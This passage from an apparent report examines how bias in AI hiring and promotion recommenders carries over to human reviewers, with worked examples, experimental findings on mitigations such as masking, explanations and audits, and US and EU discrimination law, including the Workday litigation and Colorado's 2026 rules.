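The phase without AI came right after the phase with it, so none of the experiments shows whether the effect lasts until the next day, let alone next year's appraisals. A case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited in the 2026 paper, offers a hint from real work. A group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions, apparently because they had intuitively picked up its criteria.

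### From people to AI and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to an AI and then to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

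Another 50 people then did the task with the network's help. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their mind. When the two disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. Their own first answers also gradually shifted, from "more sad" 50% of the time before using the network to 56% on average while using it and 61% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they weren't copying its answer for that set.

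People who saw other humans' answers instead of the network's showed no significant shift. This was partly because the human answers were less biased and partly because people reacted differently to an AI. Participants who were told that the network was another person still became more biased, but only reached 55% in the last block.

In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what share of moving dots were going to the right. After they used an algorithm deliberately biased to overestimate this share by about 25 percentage points, their estimates rose by about 2 points from their baseline. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for longer, and their bias reached 5 points. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the same process can also spread good judgement. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but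 the two effects were equally large.

In the task closest to employment, participants picked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a White man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Between two rounds of this task, participants saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%, compared with a change from 28% to 27% in a control group that saw abstract patterns. The task measured a stereotype about who holds a job rather than a decision about who deserves one, and participants had no information about anyone's abilities.

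Glickman and Sharot note that nobody knows how long these effects last. If they last in workplaces, they would also distort measurements of AI's influence. Suppose managers who have never used a recommender produce an impact ratio of 1, the AI has a ratio of 0.8 and assisted managers have a ratio of 0.9, so pass-through is 0.5. If the only managers available for comparison used the tool last year and retain some of its bias, their unaided ratio might be 0.95, and pass-through would appear to be only 0.33.

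### Approved recommendations as training data

Bias can also carry over without changing anyone's mind. When a manager approves the AI's suggestion, the promotion goes into the employer's records, and a vendor may use it as an example of whom to recommend next time. Jobindex's recommender, for instance, learned from the responses to recruiters' past contacts with candidates.

Training each new model on decisions influenced by the last one doesn't necessarily make bias grow. Suppose a model recommends women for promotion at a rate 10 percentage points lower than men, managers would show no gap without it, and half of the model's gap carries over into their decisions (a pass-through of 0.5). The gap in actual promotions is then 5 points. If the next model copies those decisions exactly, its gap is 5 points, the managers reduce it to 2.5, and the bias gradually disappears. If the managers have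 a bias of their own, the gap settles at their level instead.

One of two ways the bias could persist is that managers carry it into later decisions. If they retain half of the first 5-point gap, their unaided gap becomes 2.5 points, and their gap with the second model's help is 3.75 points, instead of the 2.5 it would be without any carry-over.

Training can also enlarge a gap. Suppose an employer promoted 55% of eligible men and 45% of eligible women, and nothing else in its data predicts who got promoted. A model that recommends anyone with a better than even chance of promotion will recommend every man and no woman. A model that reports the chances as scores would keep the gap at 10 points, but applying a 50% cut-off to those scores would produce the same recommendations as the first model. If each round of training doubles the gap and managers then halve it, the gap stays the same from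 one model to the next, but if training triples it and managers still only halve it, the gap grows with each new model until it reaches some limit.

Glickman and Sharot found this kind of amplification with the faces. Their network reproduced a 3-point bias when trained on accurate labels, but classified every set as "more sad" when trained on random labels with the same bias. Participants' real answers were noisy, and training on them increased the bias from 3 points to 15. The next group of participants adopted about two fifths of the network's bias, so the human bias roughly doubled in one cycle. Promotion decisions are probably noisy too, since managers often disagree about who deserves one. But the experiment tested a general bias towards one answer, not a gap between groups of people, and no study seems to have followed an employer's recommender through several rounds of retraining.

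### When past discrimination makes a model favour its victims

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show mathematically that if managers have discriminated against a group, a model trained on the results can favour that group more than it would have if the managers had been fair. They call this *bias reversal*, and it is the opposite of the danger that people often summarise as "bias in, bias out".

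As a simplified example, suppose a group of men and women have identical records, so a model can tell them apart only by sex. Their manager also privately rates each person from 1 to 10, but nobody records the ratings. Every rating is equally common among men and women, and each person's performance after promotion would match their rating. The manager promotes men rated at least 6 but women only if they are rated at least 8.

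The promoted men perform at an average of 8 and the promoted women at an average of 9, because the women had to be better to get through. What the next model learns depends on what its developers ask it to predict:

| What the model predicts | Men | Women | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, using only people who won promotion | 8 | 9 | Women |
| Whether the manager promoted the person | 50% | 30% | Men |
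| Performance, counting everyone not promoted as zero | 4.0 | 2.7 | Men |

If the manager became more biased and promoted only women who scored at least 9, the model in the top row would predict 9.5 for women and favour them even more. The other two models would favour men more. None of the three models is accurate, since the men and women in the example are equally good. Bias reversal means that more past discrimination against a group makes the model more favourable to that group than it would otherwise be, though the model may still favour the other group.

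Bias reversal in their main model depends on several conditions. The employer must observe performance only for the people it selected. The manager must discriminate by setting a higher bar for one group, while using accurate information that isn't in the data. The AI must be trained to predict performance, and the performance measure must be unbiased. The effect can survive random errors in the manager's judgement, but stereotypes that lead the manager to misjudge one group might change the result. The AI also needs data that states each person's group or allows it to be inferred. Without that data, the result could go either way.

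Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with police records of more than 350,000 searches in New York between 2008 and 2013. They removed some searches from the data to simulate different levels of bias against Black people. As the simulated bias increased, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband rated fewer Black people as high-risk. Models that predicted the decision to search, or that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing, rated more Black people as high-risk. Because the bias was simulated, the results show that the mechanism can work with realistic data, but not that it has happened in any workplace.

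Promotion decisions can easily violate the condition that performance measures be unbiased. If the measure is next year's rating from the same manager, and he deducts 2 points from every woman, the promoted women in the example average 7 instead of 9. The model then favours men even though it predicts "performance". An employer is more likely to avoid this if it measures performance by something the manager doesn't control, such as payroll errors, and compares people who do similar work.

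Heavy reliance on the AI can also weaken the reversal, which depends on managers using knowledge that isn't in the data. If they approve whatever the software recommends, their private impressions no longer affect who gets promoted, so the women who get through are no more impressive than their records suggest. People the software always ranks too low for promotion also never get to show how they would have performed, so a model trained on performance can't learn from them.

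## Measures to reduce the transfer of bias

Employers can try to limit how much bias reviewers adopt from AI recommendations by changing what reviewers see, when they see it, what they know about the software, or who checks their decisions. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but mostly on other tasks, such as judging criminal cases or loan applications. None of the measures helps applicants whom the software screens out before a person reviews them.

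### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A recruiter who rates a CV before seeing the software's score can't anchor on that score while reading. In the bookkeeper's case, the recruiter would record a 70, see the software's 40, and then decide whether to change the rating.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people give their own verdict before or after seeing an AI's rating. In the study, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A simulated AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. One group gave a verdict, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed their verdict. The other group saw the AI's rating before giving a verdict.

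| Share of people who were correct | Own verdict first | AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict, when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43% | 34% |
| Own verdicts in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |

Deciding first helped people form a correct opinion but did little to help them keep it. Of the 74 people who decided first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong rating and only 32 were right afterwards. That is 43%, compared with 34% of those who did not decide first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright, but another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong.

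The bottom row shows how much good advice helped. People who decided first had yet to see the AI's rating and could still change their minds, so the row doesn't quite measure a drawback of deciding first. But there may be a real drawback with experienced staff. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also led experts to make less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. If the recommender is fairer than the recruiter, deciding first could preserve the recruiter's bias.

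The order in which recruiters see information probably matters for AI-written summaries too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when they came first and were negative, and much less when shoppers had already read the reviews. The study tested shoppers rather than recruiters, but showing recruiters the CV before the summary takes no extra effort.

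Rating every CV first would use up most of the four hours and forty minutes that the software was supposed to save on the payroll job's 140 applications, and a rushed recruiter may just type in a placeholder. The recruiter could instead rate a random 14 of the 140 first, which would take about half an hour at two minutes each. Those ratings would also give the employer an unaided baseline for measuring pass-through.

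### Hiding names and other identity cues

Hiding names, photos and pronouns is meant to limit the effect of the reviewer's own preferences. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Yamashita and colleagues, 2024) cites orchestral auditions, where the share of women selected rose when judges couldn't see the players. In the web developer experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, the gap between men's and women's ratings nearly disappeared when names were hidden. A milder measure is to show these details later. The same 2024 paper describes a mock dating site where users showed less racial bias if they saw a person's profile information first.

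Masking doesn't correct a score that is already biased, and hiding names from the software as well leaves proxies such as languages and hobbies.

Masking can increase how much of the software's bias reaches the final decision, because reviewers who can't see which group a candidate belongs to can't compensate for bias against that group. In the German experiment with Turkish-named applicants, participants undid about 4 of the 10 points of bias, which they could hardly have done without seeing the names. Masking should therefore help most where reviewers share the software's bias, and could do harm where they would have corrected it. An employer that masks applications also needs to keep the group data where an auditor can use it.

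### Explaining the recommendation

Many tools can show which words or facts contributed most to a score. In theory, a reviewer who sees a bad reason will reject the recommendation. Experiments have found that explanations change which recommendations people accept, but don't reliably improve their decisions.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people recruited online to read short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, whose mistakes followed the stereotype of male professors and female teachers. One group saw no explanation of the recommendations, a second saw words related to the job highlighted, and a third saw words associated with gender highlighted.

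Explanations didn't make participants significantly more accurate, and average accuracy in the groups ranged from 57% to 59%. But explanations changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without them, participants misclassified 41% of the female professors as teachers and 22% of the male professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, and highlighting job-related words widened it.

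The improvement came from people overriding more of the stereotypical recommendations, including correct ones. Participants who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%, but neither group was better at identifying the wrong ones. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the highlighting was about gender than when it was about the job. This should worry anyone buying such a tool, since a vendor could get reviewers to accept more recommendations by changing the highlighting without fixing the bias.

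Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a similar test with loans. Their 350 participants each assessed 20 applicants with help from an AI that was biased against women. In every set of ten, it predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants saw predictions based directly on gender, while others saw predictions based on the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

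Some participants saw a chart of how much weight the AI gave each fact. The chart helped people notice the bias when it listed gender, but not when the bias came through the applicant's university. In both versions, people with the chart approved fewer women than people without it did. Some seem to have adopted the AI's reasons as their own, writing that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college. Accuracy rose, but the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often, which meant that using gender made people more accurate.

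Halfway through the study, the researchers told all participants that the AI had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some which colleges were associated with women. One participant reasoned that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". People without the chart didn't significantly change their decisions after the disclosure, but those who had the chart in the university version approved more women. However, people who had both the chart and the disclosure made no fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the disclosure mostly offset the chart's harmful effect.

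Explanations increased the bias that participants adopted from the AI, but participants in every condition were still fairer than the AI alone.

More recent evidence gives little reason to expect explanations in general to work better. Vicente and Matute's 2026 paper on warnings cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also take time to read. Participants in Schoeffer and colleagues' study took about ten minutes to complete the survey without explanations and between twelve and thirteen with them, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering questions about the highlighting.

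### Warnings

The cheapest measure is a warning meant to make reviewers check the AI's recommendations more carefully. Vicente and Matute tested the wording of such a warning with 175 students, using their invented medical task in which an AI always mislabels one type of tissue sample. Some students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some got no figure. The table shows their error rates on the samples the AI mislabeled.

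| What students learned about the AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

The two figures mean the same thing, but "20% wrong" seems to have worked better. The evidence for this is thin. The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, and the differences after the AI was removed could be due to chance. Encouragingly, students who received the warning didn't start rejecting the AI's correct recommendations.

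A more general warning did much less in a later experiment. The error rate on the critical samples was 32% for people who received the warning, 35% for those who used the AI without it, and 4% for those who worked without AI. The warning removed only about a tenth of the errors the AI added. In the European Commission's experiment, an explicit warning about discrimination had no visible effect on how often professionals followed the advice.

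Misjudging the AI's error rate may not be the main reason people follow its mistakes. The students who received no figure guessed afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their guess was closer to the true 17% than those of the other two groups, yet they had followed the AI's mistakes the most.

### Bias training and the implicit-association test

Training addresses the reviewer's own stereotypes. Many employers' courses include an *implicit-association test*, which takes about five minutes and measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, such as a racial group and high status.

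In the experiment on racially biased advice, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take such a test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. When participants took the test first, choices shifted by about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The combined effect of test order and job status was statistically significant, but no pairwise comparison was, so the result doesn't establish a change for any particular group of candidates or type of job.

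The details also make it hard to call the shift an improvement. For high-status jobs, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher among people who took the test first. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the shift came from a 12.6% lower preference for them in low-status jobs, such as usher. This also goes against the stereotype, but it doesn't help Asian applicants for those jobs.

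The result also doesn't show that the test made anyone less dependent on the AI, because the estimate covers all the rounds together, including those without advice. If the test changed people's choices by the same amount with and without the AI, pass-through would stay the same. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways of reminding people about stereotypes might work as well.

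Ordinary company training has a disappointing record. Yang and colleagues describe a large company that showed employees their implicit-association results and taught them about gender stereotypes. Attitudes improved, but employees didn't choose women more often as mentors or top performers. They explain this with a psychological account of bias correction, in which a person has to know about the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust for it. Courses mostly deal with awareness and motivation. A recruiter who has learned only that "AI can be biased" doesn't know whose scores to adjust, in which direction, or by how much.

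Yang and colleagues tried to supply the missing information with an AI tutor. They recruited 99 people who had favoured White people or men in a first test, which asked them to predict from 100 profiles who had a high income or who was a credit risk. Half saw only their own rates, for example that they had rated 25.4% of White people and 12.2% of non-White people as having a high income. The others also saw an AI's estimate of the criteria they were using, a fairer set of criteria, and examples of judgments they should have made differently.

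After five rounds, many people in both groups had become fairer, with no significant difference between the groups. The tutor did make people think harder about fairness, though 9 of the 49 who used it ended up less sure what the word meant.

It isn't clear how much either kind of feedback helped. Every participant saw at least their selection rates, so there was no comparison group without feedback. The researchers had also picked people for their biased scores on the first test, and some of them would have scored lower on a second test by chance. Participants were told to treat the groups equally and could earn a bonus for doing so, which few recruiters can. Still, showing recruiters their own selection rates is far simpler than building a tutor, though most recruiters would need to make hundreds of decisions before their rates were reliable.

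### A second person to review overrides

Some employers might ask a second person to approve any decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. This is meant to keep reviewers from overriding it selectively, for example by advancing low-scoring men more often than low-scoring women.

A second person who can only cancel overrides can't make the outcome fairer than the AI's own recommendations. In the earlier example, where the AI favoured men by 20 points, cancelling every override would narrow the selective reviewer's gap from 32 points to 20 but widen the deferential reviewer's from 16 to 20.

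*Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a paper on second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, notes that people both accept wrong recommendations and reject accurate ones. Reviewing only the recommendations that recruiters reject misses the wrong ones they accept. It also makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, so recruiters may stop overriding it, as some advisers in the Polish job centres seem to have done when managers discouraged overrides.

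A better design would send the second person a random sample of all decisions, both accepted and overridden, without the AI's score or the first reviewer's choice, since the second person may anchor on both. At two minutes per application, checking one in five of the 140 payroll applications would take just under an hour.

### Auditing the reviewer and the recommender together

To find out whether any of these measures works, an employer has to test its reviewers and its recommender as a pair. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues comes close to a template. The employer prepares candidates who are equally qualified but differ in the signals of group membership, and randomly assigns reviewers to four conditions, or arms:

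- no AI, which gives the baseline
- a neutral AI, which recommends both groups equally
- the AI as deployed
- the AI with its preference reversed, so that the group it favoured is now at the same disadvantage

The employer then compares final choices by group. Suppose reviewers repeatedly choose between a man and an equally qualified woman, and without AI they pick the woman half the time. In team A, an AI recommendation makes either candidate 15 percentage points more likely to be chosen. In team B, it raises a man's chance by 20 points but a woman's by only 10.

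| Arm | AI recommends the woman | Team A picks the woman | Team B picks the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 50% | 50% |
| Neutral AI | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| AI as deployed | 30% | 44% | 39% |
| AI reversed | 70% | 56% | 51% |

Team A's pass-through is 0.3 whichever group the AI favours. Team B's is 0.55 with the deployed AI and 0.05 with the reversed one, so team B shows selective adherence, following the AI's bias mainly when it favours one particular group. Without the reversed arm, team B would appear to rely slightly too much on the AI in general.

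An audit of the model alone would give the same result for both teams, because they use the same model. Counting overrides wouldn't distinguish the teams either. With the deployed AI, team A overrides 35% of recommendations and team B overrides 33%. With the neutral AI, both override exactly 35%, even though only team B disadvantages women.

A low override rate is also hard to interpret by itself. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with software that predicts reoffending, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. This looks like deference, but some officials might have reached the same conclusions without the software. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred from cases where a person's first decision already matches the AI's.

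Where reviewers give scores, an employer can also measure the shift in each one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, uses this formula:

reliance = |assisted − unaided| ÷ (|assisted − AI| + |assisted − unaided|)

If the recruiter lowers the bookkeeper's score from 70 to 55 after seeing the AI's 40, reliance is 15/30, or 0.5, the same as pass-through. But the reliance formula ignores direction, which matters in an audit of bias. If the recruiter instead raised the score to 80, reliance would be 0.2, whereas pass-through would be −0.33.

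In the four-arm audit, reviewers who have used the tool for years may carry its bias into the no-AI arm, so new staff or people from another office make a better baseline. Reversing the AI's preference for real applicants would be indefensible, so the audit has to use invented candidates or candidates from closed vacancies. Reviewers who realise this may judge more fairly than usual. Matched candidates also exaggerate the AI's influence, so the audit should include some pairs in which one candidate is clearly better.

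The audit also takes a lot of recruiters' time. Detecting team A's drop from 50% to 44% with 80% power takes about 1,080 choices in each arm. With four arms and two minutes per choice, that is 144 hours. It would take longer if each recruiter made many of the choices, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A large employer or a vendor could spend that time once for each major version of a tool, but a firm that hires ten people a year could not.

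### Correcting the recommender first

Wilson and colleagues argue that because people rely so heavily on recommendations, it is important that the recommendations be unbiased to begin with. If reviewers would show no gap by themselves, the gap they adopt is the AI's gap multiplied by pass-through. If the AI's gap is 20 points and pass-through is 0.5, reviewers adopt a gap of 10 points. A warning as weak as the one in Vicente and Matute's later experiment would reduce that to about 9 points. Halving the AI's gap would reduce it to 5 points, and would also help applicants whom no reviewer sees.

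Correcting a model also takes work only once per version, while asking recruiters to spend an extra minute on each of 140 applications adds two hours and twenty minutes to every vacancy and depends on them still being careful at the end of the pile.

Employers can't always correct a biased model. Goyal and colleagues write that known biases would ideally be fixed in the model, but that users often have limited access to it and some fixes are only superficial. An employer in that position can still press the vendor for a fix, change a cut-off or switch the feature off.

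A fair recommender also won't correct bias in the reviewers themselves, such as that of the managers at the Swedish food retailer. The neutral arm of the audit shows an employer in advance roughly what would happen if the recommender were fixed. Team A would return to choosing women half of the time. Team B would still choose them only 45% of the time, and would need masking or some other measure aimed at the reviewers.

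## Legal responsibility when a person approves a biased recommendation

When a recruiter approves a biased recommendation, the employer usually remains responsible for the result. Neither US nor EU discrimination law excuses an employer because software suggested a rejection or because a person agreed to it. But the recruiter's approval lets the vendor argue that it didn't make the decision, and can exempt the software from some of the rules for automated decisions.

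### Intent and adverse impact in US law

US federal law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. An employer discriminates intentionally if it treats someone worse because of race, sex, age or another protected trait. It can also discriminate unintentionally, if a practice it can't justify has an adverse impact on a protected group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the adverse impact. The employer must then show that the practice is relevant to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

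An employer can be liable for a biased screening tool even if a person reviews its results and the final result is fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Connecticut used a written test to decide which employees to consider for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then chose among those who had passed, promoting 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of all the white ones. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that black candidates who had failed the test could still sue. An employer whose software filters out too many women therefore can't defend the filter by showing that its recruiters favoured the women who got through.

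The federal government has cut back its enforcement of this part of the law. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority. That September, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statutes, would close pending complaints that relied only on adverse impact. The order didn't repeal the statutes, and applicants can still sue on their own. But an applicant usually knows only their own result, and detecting a gap between groups can take hundreds of applications.

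A job applicant alleging age discrimination would have a harder case than one alleging race or sex discrimination. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over adverse impact. The California court in the Workday case, however, has let applicants' claims proceed. Even there, an employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

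### Does cat's paw liability fit software?

An employer can be liable for intentional discrimination even if the person who made the final decision had no prejudice. Lawyers call this *cat's paw* liability, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it, which he denied. The hospital's vice-president of human resources, who didn't share their hostility, reviewed his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts from a prohibited motive, intends the act to cause a dismissal or similar harm, and the act is a proximate (reasonably direct) cause of that harm. *Staub*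 applied a statute that protects service members, but the Court noted that the statute is similar to Title VII, and lower courts have used the same reasoning in Title VII cases.

An employer can still be liable after an independent review if the reviewer relies on the biased supervisor's account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from that account. This part of the ruling fits AI well, because a recruiter who checks the software's score against the software's summary is in much the same position as a personnel manager who checks a supervisor's complaint against a file the supervisor wrote.

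The cat's paw doctrine requires a motive, but software that fails to recognise the bookkeeper's older vocabulary has no hostility towards her and no intention that she lose the job. To use the doctrine, she would have to find a person who had both, such as a manager who set the software to prefer recent graduates in order to keep older people out. The recruiter who innocently followed the ranking would then be the person through whom the manager discriminated.

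The managers whose past decisions trained the software are less plausible candidates. Some may have been prejudiced, but they weren't trying to harm an applicant they had never heard of, and a court might well find their influence too remote.

If an employer keeps using a tool after learning that it is biased, that alone doesn't prove intent to discriminate. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court said that intent means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" that effect. The employer's knowledge would still be useful evidence of intent, especially if a fairer version of the tool was available.

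The "generic" models in the European Commission's experiment used gender, a protected trait, to predict who would do well. A US employer that gave women lower scores because they were women would be discriminating intentionally, even if it felt no hostility toward them and only wanted accurate predictions.

Most of the software bias described so far is less direct than this, so adverse impact is the more natural claim. The federal retreat therefore weakens cases about AI more than it weakens cases about openly prejudiced managers.

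### May a reviewer compensate for the bias?

In an earlier example, a recommender forwarded too few people from group B, and a reviewer could restore equal results only by picking 10% of those forwarded from group A and 12.5% of those from B. If A and B are men and women, or two races, a US employer can't safely tell its recruiters to aim for those rates, since some people would lose their places because of their group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. But a reviewer who reads the applications, honestly finds those from B stronger and ends up picking 12.5% of them has done nothing wrong.

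In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion. It held that an employer may discard results because of a racial disparity only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for adverse impact. The Court added that employers may consider fairness to every group while designing a test.

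Correcting the software before using it is therefore much safer than adjusting its results afterwards. In the bookkeeper's case, the vendor could train the software to treat the old and new terms as descriptions of the same skills. This would help anyone who used the old terms, whatever their age.

Federal law is more permissive about age than about race. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones, though state law may. A recruiter who raised the bookkeeper's score because she was older would have a stronger legal position than one who raised a candidate's score because of race.

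Balanced shortlists have become legally riskier in the United States. Under EEOC guidance from March 2025, including or excluding people from a candidate slate because of a protected trait may be discrimination. EU law is more permissive. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a German rule that preferred women over equally qualified men for promotion where women were under-represented. The court accepted it because a man could still be promoted if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for women.

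### The vendor's argument in the Workday case

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the vendor's main defence is that people at other companies made the decisions. Judge Rita Lin rejected an early version of this argument in 2024. She ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, the employers had delegated some of the screening and rejection of applicants to its software. She didn't think it should matter whether an employer delegates that work to software or to a person. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case has continued on the claims of adverse impact.

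*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that California law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

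More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the people who joined. It also points out that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer enables and configures them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

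Human review could help Workday here even if the software was biased. If recruiters at one employer followed nearly every label and those at another ignored them, the same label would have kept applicants from many jobs at the first employer and none at the second. Workday can argue that a court therefore has to examine its role one job at a time, which would be far too expensive for most applicants. Applicants can respond that they all faced the same software, and that its effect on their chances is a common question even if recruiters' responses varied.

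The plaintiffs suing Eightfold are trying to avoid the question of who made the hiring decision. Mills explains that they rely on consumer-reporting law and allege that Eightfold created profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. This law covers companies, such as credit bureaus, that compile reports about people for others to use. If it also covers Eightfold, applicants would have rights to information about their reports no matter who made the final choice.

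### State and city rules for tools that assist a person

US states and cities have passed their own rules for AI in hiring, and those rules differ in how they treat a tool whose output a person reviews.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an independent bias audit every year and notice to candidates, but only for tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, so the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer whose recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV doesn't need an audit. The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they wouldn't reveal the bookkeeper's problem.

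Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. But Mills reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because staff had sent complaints to the wrong place.

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, require businesses to tell people about the technology in advance and generally to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. But the privacy regulations are much narrower because they apply only if the technology makes the decision without "human involvement". A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change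 the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

The law firm Littler tells employers that meeting that test takes a tool out of these privacy rules entirely, though it admits this may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. Ogletree Deakins, another firm, notes a further exception that removes the opt-out for hiring tools that only assess a person's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate. This exception covers many of the recommenders discussed here.

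Colorado makes it harder for employers to avoid legal duties by having a person review the software's recommendation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. It replaced an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. The new law dropped the earlier duty to take reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and focuses on telling people how software affected decisions about them.

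The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), under these rules the state presumes that a score influenced the decision if the employer reviewed the score before or while deciding. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently studied substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

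The employer can also point to decisions that went against the software's recommendations, although frequent overrides may come from selective adherence rather than careful review.

Business groups wanted a weaker rule. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. The US Chamber of Commerce also objected to the draft rules' presumption (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). But in most experiments on biased advice, participants had full authority to ignore the advice and many followed it anyway, so authority alone is little evidence of whether a score affected a decision.

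A rejected candidate in Colorado can ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The new reviewer has to consider the original evidence and can't default to the software's output. The adopted rules bar AI from assisting in this second review.

The Colorado law may not cover some AI-written summaries. It exempts software that only summarises or organises information for a person and produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. Software that leaves a candidate's best work out of a summary might be exempt, although the candidate could argue that choosing what to omit is an inference about what matters.

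The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but its practical effect is uncertain. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, and employers usually get 60 days to fix a violation. Staney reports that the regulations aren't yet final and that a court, in a challenge by the AI company xAI, has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

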